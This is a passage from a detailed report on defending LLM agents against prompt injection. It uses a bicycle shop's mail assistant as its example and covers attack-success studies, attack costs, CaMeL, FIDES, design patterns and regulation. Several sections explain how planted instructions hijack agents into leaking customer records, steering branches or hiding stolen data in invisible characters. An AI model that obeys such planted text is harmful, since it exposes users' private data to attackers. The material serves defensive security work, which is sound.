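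| Model and retraining method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* summarised this as the larger collection producing the weaker defence in three of four tests. That is true, but with 40 tasks, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The two Llama comparisons differ by only one and two tasks, and PISmith's collection for Llama was barely larger than RL-Hammer's, at 1,783 texts to 1,671, so those results are almost no evidence about the effect of size. The claim therefore depends on the first row, where the attacks hijacked 19 tasks instead of 11, and chance may partly explain even that difference. The two collections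 also came from different tools, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can plausibly keep earning its reward by repeating the trick in new words. Researchers studying two such tools had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack text, then measured how well the strategies found so far could explain attacks from another source. For both tools, this measure stopped improving early, while the number of texts kept growing. The researchers haven't checked the language model's grading against human judgment, so the measurement is suggestive at best.

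Their own method, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for new strategies and also changes the retraining. Afterwards, fixed attacks almost never succeeded on AgentDojo. Attackers that revised their texts over roughly 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. According to Help Net Security, the team had picked those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before any training, which makes this a demanding test. But a small model with four billion weights wrote the adaptive attacks. Given the results with Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger attacker might succeed on more than 10 percent of the tasks.

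After imitation training, Llama had low attack success rates, but it also completed only about 16 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 percent.

### From a provider's score to a developer's application

Besides the model's weights θ, the serving software s and the harness h, the success rate depends on the attacker a and the number of attempts k:

r = r(θ, s, h, a, k)

A provider's score applies only to one combination of all five. The bicycle shop's developer can use the same model weights, but he runs them in his own harness and has no control over the attackers.

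How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on the rest of the application. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. With a graphical interface and thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 percent.

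Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 as an agent that operates a computer, and with thinking on, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. The company took this as a sign that the test had become too easy and promised to develop stronger attacks. The high rate for Opus 4.6 may therefore come from stronger attacks, a more vulnerable model or both, and a developer who had relied on the earlier result couldn't have known which.

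Attack rates also depend on the model's settings, and the same setting can lower the rate in one application and raise it in another. Opus 4.5's attack rate within 200 attempts was zero with thinking on and 28.6 percent with it off. Thinking also helped Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test, where 7.0 percent of attempts succeeded with it and 17.4 percent without. But in the browser test, 31.5 percent succeeded with thinking and 17.8 percent without. Anthropic doesn't explain why the effect reversed.

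The software around the model can change how often attacks succeed, even when the model's weights and settings stay the same. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, 8.0 percent of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the extension's older safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

The choice of tools probably matters too. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was such a good attacker because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. This should be harder in their scenarios, where the tools are unrelated, than in a real application whose tools belong together. In the bicycle shop, for example, most replies do require looking up a record first.

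An attack rate applies only to the model snapshot that was tested and the channels that the testers included. The provider's figures are still useful for choosing between models if they all come from the same test and that test resembles the intended application. VentureBeat's comparison of four providers shows how rarely the figures can be used this way.

### What does an attack cost?

Nothing is secure against an attacker with unlimited time, and people don't expect other protections to be. A good safe only has to resist for longer than a burglar can stay. By this reasoning, a model that gives way after 300 attempts may be secure enough, because few attackers would try that many times. Anthropic makes part of this argument for Opus 5, calling its tests deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and repeated attempts increase the risk of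 detection.

The argument is right in principle, but it only works if an attack takes enough effort to deter someone, and the evidence suggests that attacks have taken little effort. Nasr and colleagues recorded how many attempts their search needed before its first success, leaving out the scenarios where it failed. Without a defence, the median was 13 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting raised the median for Gemini to 14, and PIGuard raised it to 46. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON took the most attempts to beat, with a median of 110.

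None of these studies gives the dollar cost of a successful attack, but the prices used earlier for the shop's own tests allow a rough estimate. A request costs about 1.2 cents, so 800 attempts on a target would cost less than $10. The attacker also has to pay for the model that writes the texts, which may well cost more. The first Gray Swan competition, in which people wrote the attacks, paid less than $5 in prize money per successful attempt. However, many participants presumably also competed for practice or reputation, and a criminal would have to find people with the same skills.

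Nasr and colleagues note that breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has, and argue that a defence that falls to a day's work on rented computers doesn't offer security in that sense. This is a fair answer to the claim that the problem is solved. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the progress of 2026, because many attackers would be deterred if an attack took far more attempts, even if it could still succeed. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were stock phrases that nobody had adapted to any target, and a more resistant model would stop nearly all of them.

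Anthropic's point about detection depends on where the attacker practises. The shop's assistant is used only at the shop, so an attacker who wants to adapt his text to it has to send real emails and learn from the replies. He can practise on the same hosted model, but he has to guess the system prompt and the tools. With a product like Microsoft 365 Copilot or a browser extension, he can make all his failed attempts on his own copy, then reuse a successful text against every other customer.

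An application can also become easier to attack after its developer has tested it. When a stronger model ran the attacking swarm, the average share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts rose from 61 to 77 percent across the seven targets. Attackers can switch to a new model as soon as it is available, even if the application stays on the snapshot that was tested and so doesn't benefit from the new model's resistance.

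Whether an attack takes enough effort to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Hardly anyone would spend a week getting one customer's address from a bicycle shop's assistant. If the same assistant could issue refunds of any size, or if thousands of shops used it, a week's work might be very profitable. The developer can't do much to make a hosted model harder to fool, but he decides how much the assistant can give away if someone fools it.

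## What can a developer secure without changing the model?

A developer can't make a hosted model immune to hostile text, but can assume that an attacker controls the model's output and use the surrounding software to limit what that output can do. For example, the developer can restrict a reply tool so that it sends messages only to the address on the customer's record. This restriction applies however the model was hijacked, and it still holds after the provider retires that version of the model.

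*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The principle also covers the agent's answers, because a link in an answer can leak data, as happened in EchoLeak.

Limits in software are also easier to test than a model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed, and checks whether the software stops it, so the test doesn't depend on finding an injection that works. The shop's developer could do the same by having his harness request the wrong customer's record. *Bounded Agents* reports that such limits lower task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

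### Which combinations are dangerous?

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products that had this combination, and notes that vendors almost always fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different vendors, and then no single vendor can fix it.

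The trifecta describes theft, but an attacker who wants a refund or a deleted file doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
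- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant can follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The bicycle shop has to read strangers' mail and look up orders, so only the limit on sending is practical.

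An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. Even if a web page has hijacked the agent by then, it can no longer send anything out.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. One that reads strangers' text and private records, but can't act, can be tricked into telling the shop's staff that a customer is owed money when she isn't. Meta acknowledges that false answers remain possible under its rule and that the rule doesn't replace ordinary precautions.

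A finer rule is privilege reduction, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. A customer may see her own orders and nobody else's. Once her email is in the context, the assistant may therefore look up only her orders, even though the harness holds credentials for the whole database. If several outsiders have contributed text, the safe set of actions is

allowed = P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

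where P(author) is what that person could do without the assistant. An injection may still work on the model, but it gains the attacker nothing he couldn't have had by asking. This repairs the confused deputy directly. The cost appears when two customers' emails share a context, because the assistant can then look up neither one's orders. The developer has to start a new session for each email.

Permissions solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised. An employee may be allowed to cancel orders, but asking the assistant to summarise the morning's mail doesn't authorise it to cancel any.

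### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that hostile text has little to work with.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Pick the wrong action, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into the calls, such as the body of an email |
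| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and the application combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, another reads outside text without tools, and the planner handles the results by name without seeing them | Falsify those results |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the values that the program passes along |
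| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into an action | Influence the action, but not the wording of the final answer |

Map-reduce suits many office tasks. Suppose the shop's staff want to know how many emails this week complained about a particular brake pad. If one model reads them all, a single hostile email can corrupt the whole result. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each email and can answer only yes or no, so a hostile email can corrupt only the answer about itself, which its author could also have done by inventing a complaint.

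A fixed plan gives only partial protection, because planted text can still misuse the actions the plan allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant limited to two seemingly harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could make it find private files and move them to a public network drive. In another example, a user asks an email assistant to answer a message from the attacker. The plan rightly includes a search and a reply, but hidden text can change what the assistant searches for and make it encode the findings in the reply in invisible characters.

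### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the "code, then execute" pattern and adds a check on where data goes. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed two years earlier.

Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the assistant to find the latest email about parcel pickups and send tomorrow's pickup list to the address it gives. A planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program:

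```
mail    = latest_email(about = "pickups")
address = ask_reader("Which address wants the list?", mail, type = EmailAddress)
pickups = pickup_list(day = "tomorrow")
send_email(to = address, body = pickups)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and records that an outsider may have written it.
2. It gives the email to a reading model, which has no tools and must return an email address.
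3. It marks the address as derived from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
4. It fetches the pickup list and records who may read it, since the list contains customers' names.
5. Before it sends anything, it checks the shop's policy, which might require a recipient the shop already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter asks the member of staff or stops.

The dual-LLM pattern lacks the tracking and the policy check. A hostile email could supply the attacker's address, and the planner, which has no access to the address, would send the list there.

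*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, as keeping an agent's tool calls within a program determined only by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also applies the developer's policies to every tool call. Without a policy on recipients, the program above would keep its control-flow integrity and still send the list to the attacker.

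The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the reading model. The attacker can choose the values it returns but cannot add a line to the program, however the injected text is worded and however many times they try. None of the filters and trained defences that adaptive attacks defeated had this property.

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but the protection can reduce the number of tasks an application completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but without any attack CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The makers of a rival have little reason to tune a competitor's code, so 29 may be too low. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports a large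 drop, with CaMeL completing half the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks once its policy checks were switched on.

### What CaMeL leaves open

The program does not block false content in a permitted field. If staff ask for a summary of complaints, a hostile email can introduce a false claim into the summary, and the program will deliver it.

A program with branches gives an attacker more control over what it does. If the program sends a replacement whenever a customer's email describes a damaged part, anyone can trigger that branch by describing a damaged part. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this branch steering and classifies it as a violation of data-flow integrity, because the attacker adds no instructions and only supplies data that satisfies a condition.

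The tracking can also miss leaks. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable starts out public with the value "rich", and the program changes it only if a customer's balance is low. For a rich customer, the program skips the change, so CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. They also found that the software around CaMeL's interpreter can rerun a blocked program freely, and that each run can leak one more bit of a secret. These are gaps in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks, because an outsider can't normally make the planner write such programs. Python adds to the difficulty, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommended replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a simpler language designed for security.

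Connecting protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three ran CaMeL, with no policies set. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data. The coordinator included that data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

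In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0 percent with a new protocol that passes untrusted data between agents through a dedicated channel. Running CaMeL separately stopped nearly all the attacks, although the guarantee no longer applied.

Labels don't protect an application when they mark hostile text as trusted. Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction saved in an agent's memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance. MemGhost's false memories would get past a defence that tracks sources only within a session in this way. A label can also be wrong from the start, as when a hostile email is marked as trusted because it comes from a colleague's account.

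Broad tools are also hard to control. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents driven by five different models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each, and found no clear drop in successful attacks. A plausible reason is that one permitted call to a tool that runs any command can do almost anything, so controlling which tools an agent calls achieves little. The result applies only to the team's own adaptation of CaMeL, which worked at the level of shell commands, and other versions might do better.

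### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, doesn't require a complete program in advance. Its planner still decides one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, while the software attaches labels to everything the planner handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for who could have written it. When the agent combines data x and y,

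readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

A reply based on two confidential files may go only to people allowed to read both. An outsider who contributed to either file counts as an author of the reply.

Policies use these labels to decide which actions to allow. One policy allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it. The first policy works much like privilege reduction, because an agent that reads a stranger's email loses access to its consequential tools.

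FIDES keeps untrusted tool results out of the planner's context, because an email agent that read them directly would almost immediately lose access to actions that require a trusted context. It stores the results as variables and shows the planner only their names. If the planner needs information from an email, such as whether it asks for a meeting, it can have an isolated model answer yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer false, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

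The formal confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, means that secret data never flows directly to a place where an outsider can read it. An outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent uses. If the assistant writes to a debt collector only about customers with unpaid bills, anyone who knows it wrote about a customer can infer that the customer has an unpaid bill. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would block most useful actions.

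In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
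| FIDES, policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the paper's main comparison, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. A developer would more likely compare it with the unprotected agent he already has, and by that comparison FIDES loses about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Part of the loss occurred because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1 instead, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks.

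The result of zero successful attacks also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Developers of real applications have no such list of attacks, so they have to work out which fields a stranger could write to, and they may miss some.

### The support-mail assistant, redesigned

CaMeL assumes a trusted request from which a model can plan. In the bicycle shop, the request is the stranger's email, so the developer writes the plan himself, once, for all emails:

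1. The mail server checks that the sender's address is genuine. The harness starts a new session for each email.
2. A reading model without tools sees the email. It returns a category from a fixed list, such as "where is my order", and an eight-digit order number if there is one. The harness rejects any other output.
3. The harness looks up the order and continues only if it belongs to the sender's address.
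4. The harness picks a standard reply for the category and fills in the status and delivery date from the database. It copies nothing from the email or from notes that customers can edit.
5. The harness sends the reply to the address on the customer's record.
6. Everything else goes to the staff, who see the email as plain text, without images or working links. Refunds and changes of address always go to them.

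The hostile email described at the start contained a request for another customer's details. Even if the reading model follows the email's instructions completely, it can return only a category and a number. If the number belongs to someone else's order, step 3 stops the process. The design also satisfies Meta's rule, because the reading model processes untrusted text but has no access to the database and can't send anything.

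| Attack | In the new design |
|---|---|
| Obtain another customer's details | Blocked at the lookup |
| Have the assistant write to an outside address | Blocked, since no model chooses the recipient |
| Put a false promise or a hostile link in a reply | Blocked, since no model writes the reply |
| Spread to other assistants through replies | Blocked, since replies contain none of the attacker's text |
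| Get an email into the wrong category | Possible; the sender gets the wrong standard reply, or the staff get more work |
| Claim falsely that a parcel arrived damaged | Possible; the staff have to judge the claim |
| Write from a customer's stolen mailbox | Possible; exposes that customer's orders |
| Send thousands of emails that need a person | Possible |

The shop loses some useful functions. A customer who writes from a new address no longer gets an automatic answer, and neither does someone asking about a present a friend ordered. Emails with two questions and requests to leave a parcel with a neighbour go to the staff. Replies read like form letters. The assistant isn't really an agent any more. A web form could do much of its work, although customers can still write in their own words.

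The developer can restore some of the lost functionality. A second model could write friendlier replies from the order record and the category, as long as it is given neither the email nor any notes that customers wrote. A model that reads the whole email could draft answers to unusual questions for a member of staff to approve. The safety of those answers would then depend on the person who approves them.

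### Filters, confirmation and logs

Filters that look for injections do badly against attackers who adapt or who match the style of the surrounding document. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) cites Pai's finding that injections written in a document's own professional vocabulary got past standard detectors more than 90 percent of the time. According to Chang and colleagues, an attacker can also split an instruction between two documents that each look harmless, or write it in a language or code that the main model can interpret but the detector can't.

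Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. His argument holds for determined attackers, but a simple filter would still remove many of the stock injection phrases that are common on the web.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and its filter wrongly flags 1 percent of honest mail. The filter will flag about ten honest emails for every hostile one the shop receives. If the harness deletes flagged mail, the shop loses customers. If it sends flagged mail to the staff, they spend a few minutes checking it, and the filter does some good. The redesigned assistant could use a filter this way because it doesn't depend on the filter being right.

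Human confirmation works only if the person can see what will happen. In the July attacks on coding agents, forged facts prevented this. Chang and colleagues note that a reviewer can't judge hidden text unless the screen shows everything the model received. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer may approve an email that contains stolen data in invisible characters. Checking a draft is even harder through a voice assistant.

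People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and the CaMeL paper raises the same concern about its own requests. Willison adds that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag. These warnings and this anecdote don't measure how often people approve an agent's harmful actions, but the mechanism is plausible enough to design for. If the staff approve 200 harmless replies a day, they will probably approve a hostile one too. If they approve only refunds, and the harness shows the amount, order and account from the database, they have few decisions to make and reliable facts for each.

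A log can help the shop find out which customers an attack affected, though it can't recall an email that has already been sent. If the harness records whose text was in the context at each tool call and where each argument came from, software can search the log for mismatches, such as a query for one customer's record during a session about another customer's email. Without that information, the query would look ordinary. The log will contain private data and attackers' text, so the developer has to restrict access to it and keep it away from any agent with powerful tools.

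### Do general-purpose agents need what these rules forbid?

The main objection to all these designs is that they forbid the combinations that make agents useful. A personal assistant has to read mail from strangers, see the calendar and send replies. A coding agent reads bug reports from the public, works on private code and runs commands. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

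Some tests support the objection. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses open-ended tasks in which an agent has to adapt its plan as it goes. Under attack, undefended GPT-4o completed about half the tasks on both AgentDyn and AgentDojo. Most of the defences tested kept completion above 50 percent on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, agents using any of the defences built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

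Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner isn't allowed to see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write branches in advance for whatever might appear. The average program had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 and 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of it never ran. The agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected models. It was also open to branch steering. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send it to a hostile website, because the plan included dismissing cookie notices.

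Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, so they ask which useful agents can. A more limited agent is enough for many firms. The bicycle shop, for example, needed only one that could answer common questions about orders.

Many tasks also need less freedom than agents usually get. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. The sequence didn't depend on it in 95 percent of the office tasks, 90 percent of the travel tasks, and about 56 percent of the banking and 57 percent of the Slack tasks. These shares suggest that a fixed plan would be enough for much real work, although a benchmark isn't a sample of that work.

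The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried their protocol with five models and found that the more capable ones tended to lose less. Better engineering may help too. Garby and colleagues built an agent that always enforces its data-flow rules, and it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Attacks on the agent succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

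Better planning can't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, as in many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed. The document then determines the agent's actions, and labels can't establish whether its author should have that power. A developer can still limit those actions, for example by letting an invoice trigger a payment only to a supplier already on file, and only up to the amount of the order. If the developer lifts such limits so that the agent can complete the failed tasks, security again depends on the model resisting injected instructions. That may be acceptable for a coding agent on a disposable computer that holds no secrets, but it is much harder to justify for an agent that can pay bills.

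## What counts as adequate assurance, and who is responsible?

Before the bicycle shop connects its assistant to real customers' mail, somebody has to decide whether its protections are good enough. Engineers who make such decisions about railways and nuclear plants often write an assurance case, which states a claim about the system, the evidence for it, the argument connecting them, and the assumptions the argument depends on. A critic can then challenge the assumptions one at a time.

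### Two cases for the support-mail assistant

The table sets out two short cases. The model-based case covers the original assistant, where the model looks up records and sends replies. The code-based case covers the redesigned assistant, where the model only sorts the mail.

| | Model-based case | Code-based case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not follow instructions planted in an email | No planted instruction can make the assistant send a customer's record to anyone but that customer |
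| Argument | The provider trained the model to ignore such instructions, and it nearly always did so in tests | Even if an attacker controls the model's output, the harness accepts only a category and an order number, checks that the order belongs to the sender, and replies only to the address on record |
| Evidence | The provider's attack success rates; the shop's own tests with 500 hostile emails | The harness's code; tests that feed it hostile output; a list of everything the model can reach |
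| Assumptions | Attackers are no better than the testers; the shop's mail resembles the test material; the model, its settings and the provider's filters stay as they were | The addresses on record are right; nobody has taken over a customer's mailbox; the harness, database and mail server have no other flaws |

The evidence in the model-based case contradicts its claim, because an attack success rate above zero means that the model sometimes does follow planted instructions. Suppose one hostile email arrives each day, and each has the 0.2 percent chance of success that Anthropic measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 5. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is

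1 − 0.998^365 ≈ 52%

This could be too high, since most hostile emails are probably cruder than the attacks in that benchmark, or far too low if somebody tailors attacks to this shop. The evidence would support a more modest claim, such as that the model will ignore most stock injections. That might be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for the staff, but not for one that can email any customer's record to anybody.

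In the code-based case, the claim in the table can be true, and anyone who can read the code can check most of the argument for it. The remaining assumptions are about mailboxes, databases and servers, which security engineers already know how to examine. A broader claim that no planted instruction can send customer records outside the firm would be false, because the assistant's job is to send customers their own order details.

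The claim covers only what the assistant sends from the shop's records. It does not cover staff falling for fraudulent emails, or the text of customers' emails, which goes to the provider each time the model reads one. A claim about how long the provider keeps that text would need a separate case, and most of the evidence would be the provider's own statements.

### When something changes

An assurance case holds only while its assumptions do.

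| Change | Model-based case | Code-based case |
|---|---|---|
| The shop moves to a new snapshot | Rerun all the hostile emails and add attacks written for newer models | The security argument stands; check that the new model still sorts honest mail correctly |
| The provider alters a filter but keeps the model's name | Earlier results may no longer apply, and the shop may not know | No effect |
| The provider runs a new tool, such as web search, on its own servers | Switch it off, or retest with it on | Switch it off, because the model could use it to pass on the text of the email |
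| Somebody publishes a new way to write injections | Add it to the tests and rerun them | No effect |
| The developer lets a model that has read the email write the reply | Rerun the tests, since the harness has changed | The argument needs new limits on what the reply can contain |

If snapshots last about 14 months, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shop will have to rebuild the model-based case about once a year, on dates the provider chooses. The code-based case mostly needs new work when the developer changes his own code, and he can do that work before releasing the change.

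### What standards ask of developers

The most detailed European standard on the subject is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223), which the standards organisation ETSI adopted in December 2025. It succeeds TS 104 223, the specification that David C recommends in his advice for the National Cyber Security Centre. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for conformance and "should" marks a recommendation.

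The ETSI standard uses "Developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, which includes both OpenAI and the person who builds the shop's assistant. A "System Operator" embeds a system in a business and keeps it running. If the shop builds and runs its own assistant, it has both roles.

Several of the requirements apply directly to someone who rents a model:

- He shall assess the AI-specific risks of any outside component, and carry out due diligence on any outside provider.
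- He shall give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.
- He shall rerun evaluations on a released model that he intends to use.
- He shall log what the system and its users do, so that somebody can investigate an incident.
- Where human oversight is one of his protections, he shall build and maintain technical measures that make it work.

ETSI also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, yet warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after a firm has applied its controls. Nobody could honestly claim that a model alone meets the requirement, but the two statements are compatible if the requirement applies to the whole system, which can keep customers' records safe even when the model fails.

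The standard also requires providers to tell the operator about threats they can't resolve, and the operator must pass this on to users. Providers must supply security updates "where possible". But the standard only recommends that they share their test findings, offer preview access before a change and provide versioned interfaces, and the shop's model-based case depends on all three. A provider could therefore meet the standard and still leave its customers unable to judge how relevant its attack rates are to them.

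The standard also recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". The shop can restore an old version of its harness at any time, but not a hosted model that the provider has retired. The ETSI standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection as a risk, but its threat modelling requirement gives other attacks as examples, such as training data poisoning. A developer who worked only from that requirement could overlook the main threat to their application.

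OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, puts prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition also lists "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which starts with the hijacking of an agent's goal. These lists help developers avoid overlooking risks, but they don't define how much protection is enough.

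In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from 2023, NIST, the American standards institute, asks organisations to have policies for risks from outside suppliers, plan for failures in outside AI systems and keep monitoring the pre-trained models they use. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

Due diligence often involves a lot of paperwork, which a busy developer may be tempted to have a language model read. To test the risk, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models produce six kinds of industrial document, including summaries of how well a vendor's offer meets the buyer's requirements. Instructions hidden in the source documents succeeded in 57 percent of trials. Three of the models were small, and most attacks on them succeeded. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, followed only 10.7 percent of all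 the hidden instructions, but 45 percent of the instructions to falsify a fact.

The rates are rough, because the documents were synthetic and a program measured success by searching the output for telltale phrases. They are still a good reason to have a person read any document that an assurance case depends on.

### What a contract can cover

A firm that can't verify a supplier's work often asks for a warranty instead, but standard contracts for hosted software rarely offer much of one. They commonly provide the service "as is", without promising that it will be free of errors, and cap the supplier's liability, often at the previous year's fees. Small businesses generally can't negotiate better terms, though large customers sometimes can.

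The shop's first assistant makes three requests for each email, which together cost about 3.6 cents at the prices used earlier. At 1,000 emails a day, the shop pays the provider roughly $13,000 a year. If the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the shop could recover at most that amount, even if an attacker had emptied the customer database. It would still have to show that the provider had broken a promise in the contract, which would be hard if the contract doesn't promise resistance to injection.

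A more realistic aim is a contract that entitles the developer to information. ETSI recommends that agreements with cloud suppliers support compliance with its standard. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard likewise advises makers of digital products to check that their supplier contracts provide the vulnerability information and support they need for compliance. For a hosted model, the developer could ask for notice of changes to filters, the conditions under which published attack rates were measured, and a named contact for urgent reports.

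### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law gives the makers of digital products duties that a contract with a supplier can't remove. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, has been in force since December 2024 but applies in stages. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

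The bicycle shop's assistant is probably outside the Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the guidance, the Act covers software supplied to users who run it on their side, but normally not software they only reach remotely. The shop runs its assistant for itself and supplies it to nobody. A software firm that sold the same assistant as a desktop program or browser extension would be selling a product and would have a manufacturer's duties. Addleshaw Goddard adds that whoever assembles a product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of all of it, including the parts they bought in.

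The next question is whether the hosted model belongs to that product. The Act treats a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product when three conditions hold:

1. The processing happens at a distance.
2. The product would lose one of its functions without it.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

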